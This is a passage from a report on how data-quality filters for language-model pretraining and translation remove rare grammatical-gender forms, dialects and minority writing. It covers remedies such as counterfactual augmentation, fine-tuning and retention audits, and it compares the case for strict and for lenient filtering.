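Developers can add the missing forms after filtering instead of changing the filter. One common method is counterfactual data augmentation, which changes only the words in a sentence that mark a demographic group. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for fairness in language models, offers a one-sided version, which replaces the original sentence with the changed one, and a two-sided version, which keeps both.

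In languages with grammatical gender, articles, adjectives and sometimes verbs have to change along with the noun. For *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0*, professional linguists wrote the opposite-gender versions of sentences by hand, under rules that kept the number of words the same. A sentence that marked the gender of both the speaker and the listener needed three new versions. LLMs can now do much of this work, but the Icelandic job titles Claude invented show that someone still has to check it. Changing the gender can also make a sentence false if it is about a real person.

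Choubey and colleagues improved gender accuracy by adding gender-balanced examples, but balancing the data does not always work. The Arabic corpus's developers point out that most systems produce only one translation and have no information about the user, so even a system trained on balanced data can still choose the wrong gender when translating "I am a doctor." New examples should also be added after the QE filter, or the filter may remove them.

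Other developers work on the model instead. Garcia Estrada, Mash and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Knowledge-Infused Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, trained LLMs to identify the people in a sentence and the clues to their gender before translating it. In English-to-Spanish translation, this raised gender accuracy by 15 percentage points and narrowed the gap between genders by 27 points. The method can help only when the text contains such clues, and it does not restore the rare words that a filter removed.

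Adding text back is easiest when developers can recognise what is missing. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* reports that the DCLM quality classifier selects too little programming code. Combining the filtered web text with code selected separately for diversity gave the best overall results. Dialect text is much harder to find in a crawl than code.

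### Checking retention before release

Before releasing the data, developers can audit it by comparing each group's retention rate with that of the whole corpus. The audit can show how large a loss is, but someone must still grade a sample of the discarded text to judge whether the filter was right. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, recommend that developers publish their word-list filters and report how often these flag text about different groups. Muller and colleagues recommend using their word-counting tool to report the gender balance of translation data, but the tool finds a listed noun in only 10 to 13% of texts on average. Its lists also omit occupations, so it would miss the loss of *la bibliotecaria*.

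The choice of denominator also affects the measured gap between groups. Stranisci and colleagues report that, among sentences flagged by at least one of four harmful-content filters, the word list used for C4 flagged 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. Suppose the list flags 30 of 1,000 sentences about women and 30 of 1,000 about men, and the other filters flag a further 19 about women and 33 about men. The reported percentages would be 30 out of 49 (61%) and 30 out of 63 (48%), even though the list flags both groups at the same rate. The list probably does flag women more often, since it also removed more mentions of women in the earlier study of named people.

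Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content the filters flagged. This suggests the filters remove a lot of acceptable text. The figure does not apply to all flagged text, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the filters and other safety models disagreed.

Audits take little effort for large groups but are less informative for small ones. If a group makes up 0.1% of a corpus, a random sample of 100,000 texts contains only about 100 from that group, and the estimated retention rate can easily be off by ten percentage points.

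### How much average quality is coverage worth?

Some remedies, such as correcting a measured bias, need not lower average quality. People disagree about whether to go further and preserve variety by keeping text that really does score worse.

The best case for strict filtering is that computation is limited and models learn more from each pass over clean text. *Repetition over Diversity* reports an advantage for repeated passes over a small, strictly filtered German set at every model size tested, with no sign that the advantage was shrinking. Nait Saada and colleagues found that text selected by a quality classifier can be better training data than the high-quality set that defined the classifier. Supporters can add that minority users also benefit from a better model.

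*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* provides the best argument for keeping a broad range of text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto trained models on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. With enough passes over the data, models of 330 million parameters or more performed best when trained on the raw text. They were better even at predicting the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu, the kind of text that quality filters favour. Adding documents with their words in random order also helped the larger models.

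These results are compatible, because the German study gave its larger set only one pass. The better choice depends on how much computation is available for the amount of text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that keeping the top 3% of a web corpus worked best for training runs of 10<sup>20</sup> arithmetic operations, and keeping the top 30% for runs of 10<sup>23</sup>. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using all of a 240-trillion-token web crawl would be worthwhile only at about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, about 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite.

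Raw text overtakes filtered text much sooner when the corpus is small. With a corpus of 10 billion tokens, a model of 1 billion parameters did better on the raw text than on text from a standard set of filters after about ten passes. That takes about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, a tiny fraction of what large developers use. The case for lenient filtering may therefore be strongest for smaller languages, although these experiments measured performance on English.

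The argument is weaker for translation. Mohri and colleagues expect large models to tolerate irrelevant text but not false statements, such as repeated claims that Copenhagen is the capital of France. A wrong translation is closer to a false statement than to irrelevant text because it teaches the system an incorrect answer. Developers of translation systems still have good reason to filter out wrong translations, even if they keep rare forms and unusual styles.

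Experiments can't settle how to weigh one group's loss against everyone else's gain. Suppose a more lenient filter raises scores by 5 points on the 2% of sentences that need a rare form and lowers them by 0.2 points on the other 98%. The average falls by about 0.1 points. A developer who wants the best average would reject the filter, but one who wants to help the users the system serves worst would accept it. Both would need results for each group, and none are reported for these filtering experiments.

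### Why gender is easier to repair than dialect

Grammatical gender is often visible in a single word that a developer can change, and the source sentence may show whether that word is required. The two versions of the Arabic corpus correspond word for word, so the developers could label the gendered words automatically by comparing the versions. Most of the remedies depend on finding and changing the form in this way.

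A dialect may differ from the standard language in grammar, vocabulary and spelling at once, so rewriting a standard sentence in African American Language takes someone who knows the variety well. A careless rewrite would add to the caricatures already on the web. Separate thresholds and quotas for dialects also require a reliable classifier to identify them. If a filter lowered the threshold for all text that the classifier checked by Deas and colleagues labels as African American Language, it would mostly admit text without recognisable features of the variety.

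Preserving the writing of particular groups is even harder, since a page on plumbing may contain no sign of who wrote it. Developers could protect sources whose authors they know, such as school newspapers from rural counties, but these make up very little of the web. For the rest, they can use a more lenient threshold or softer sampling without knowing the author.
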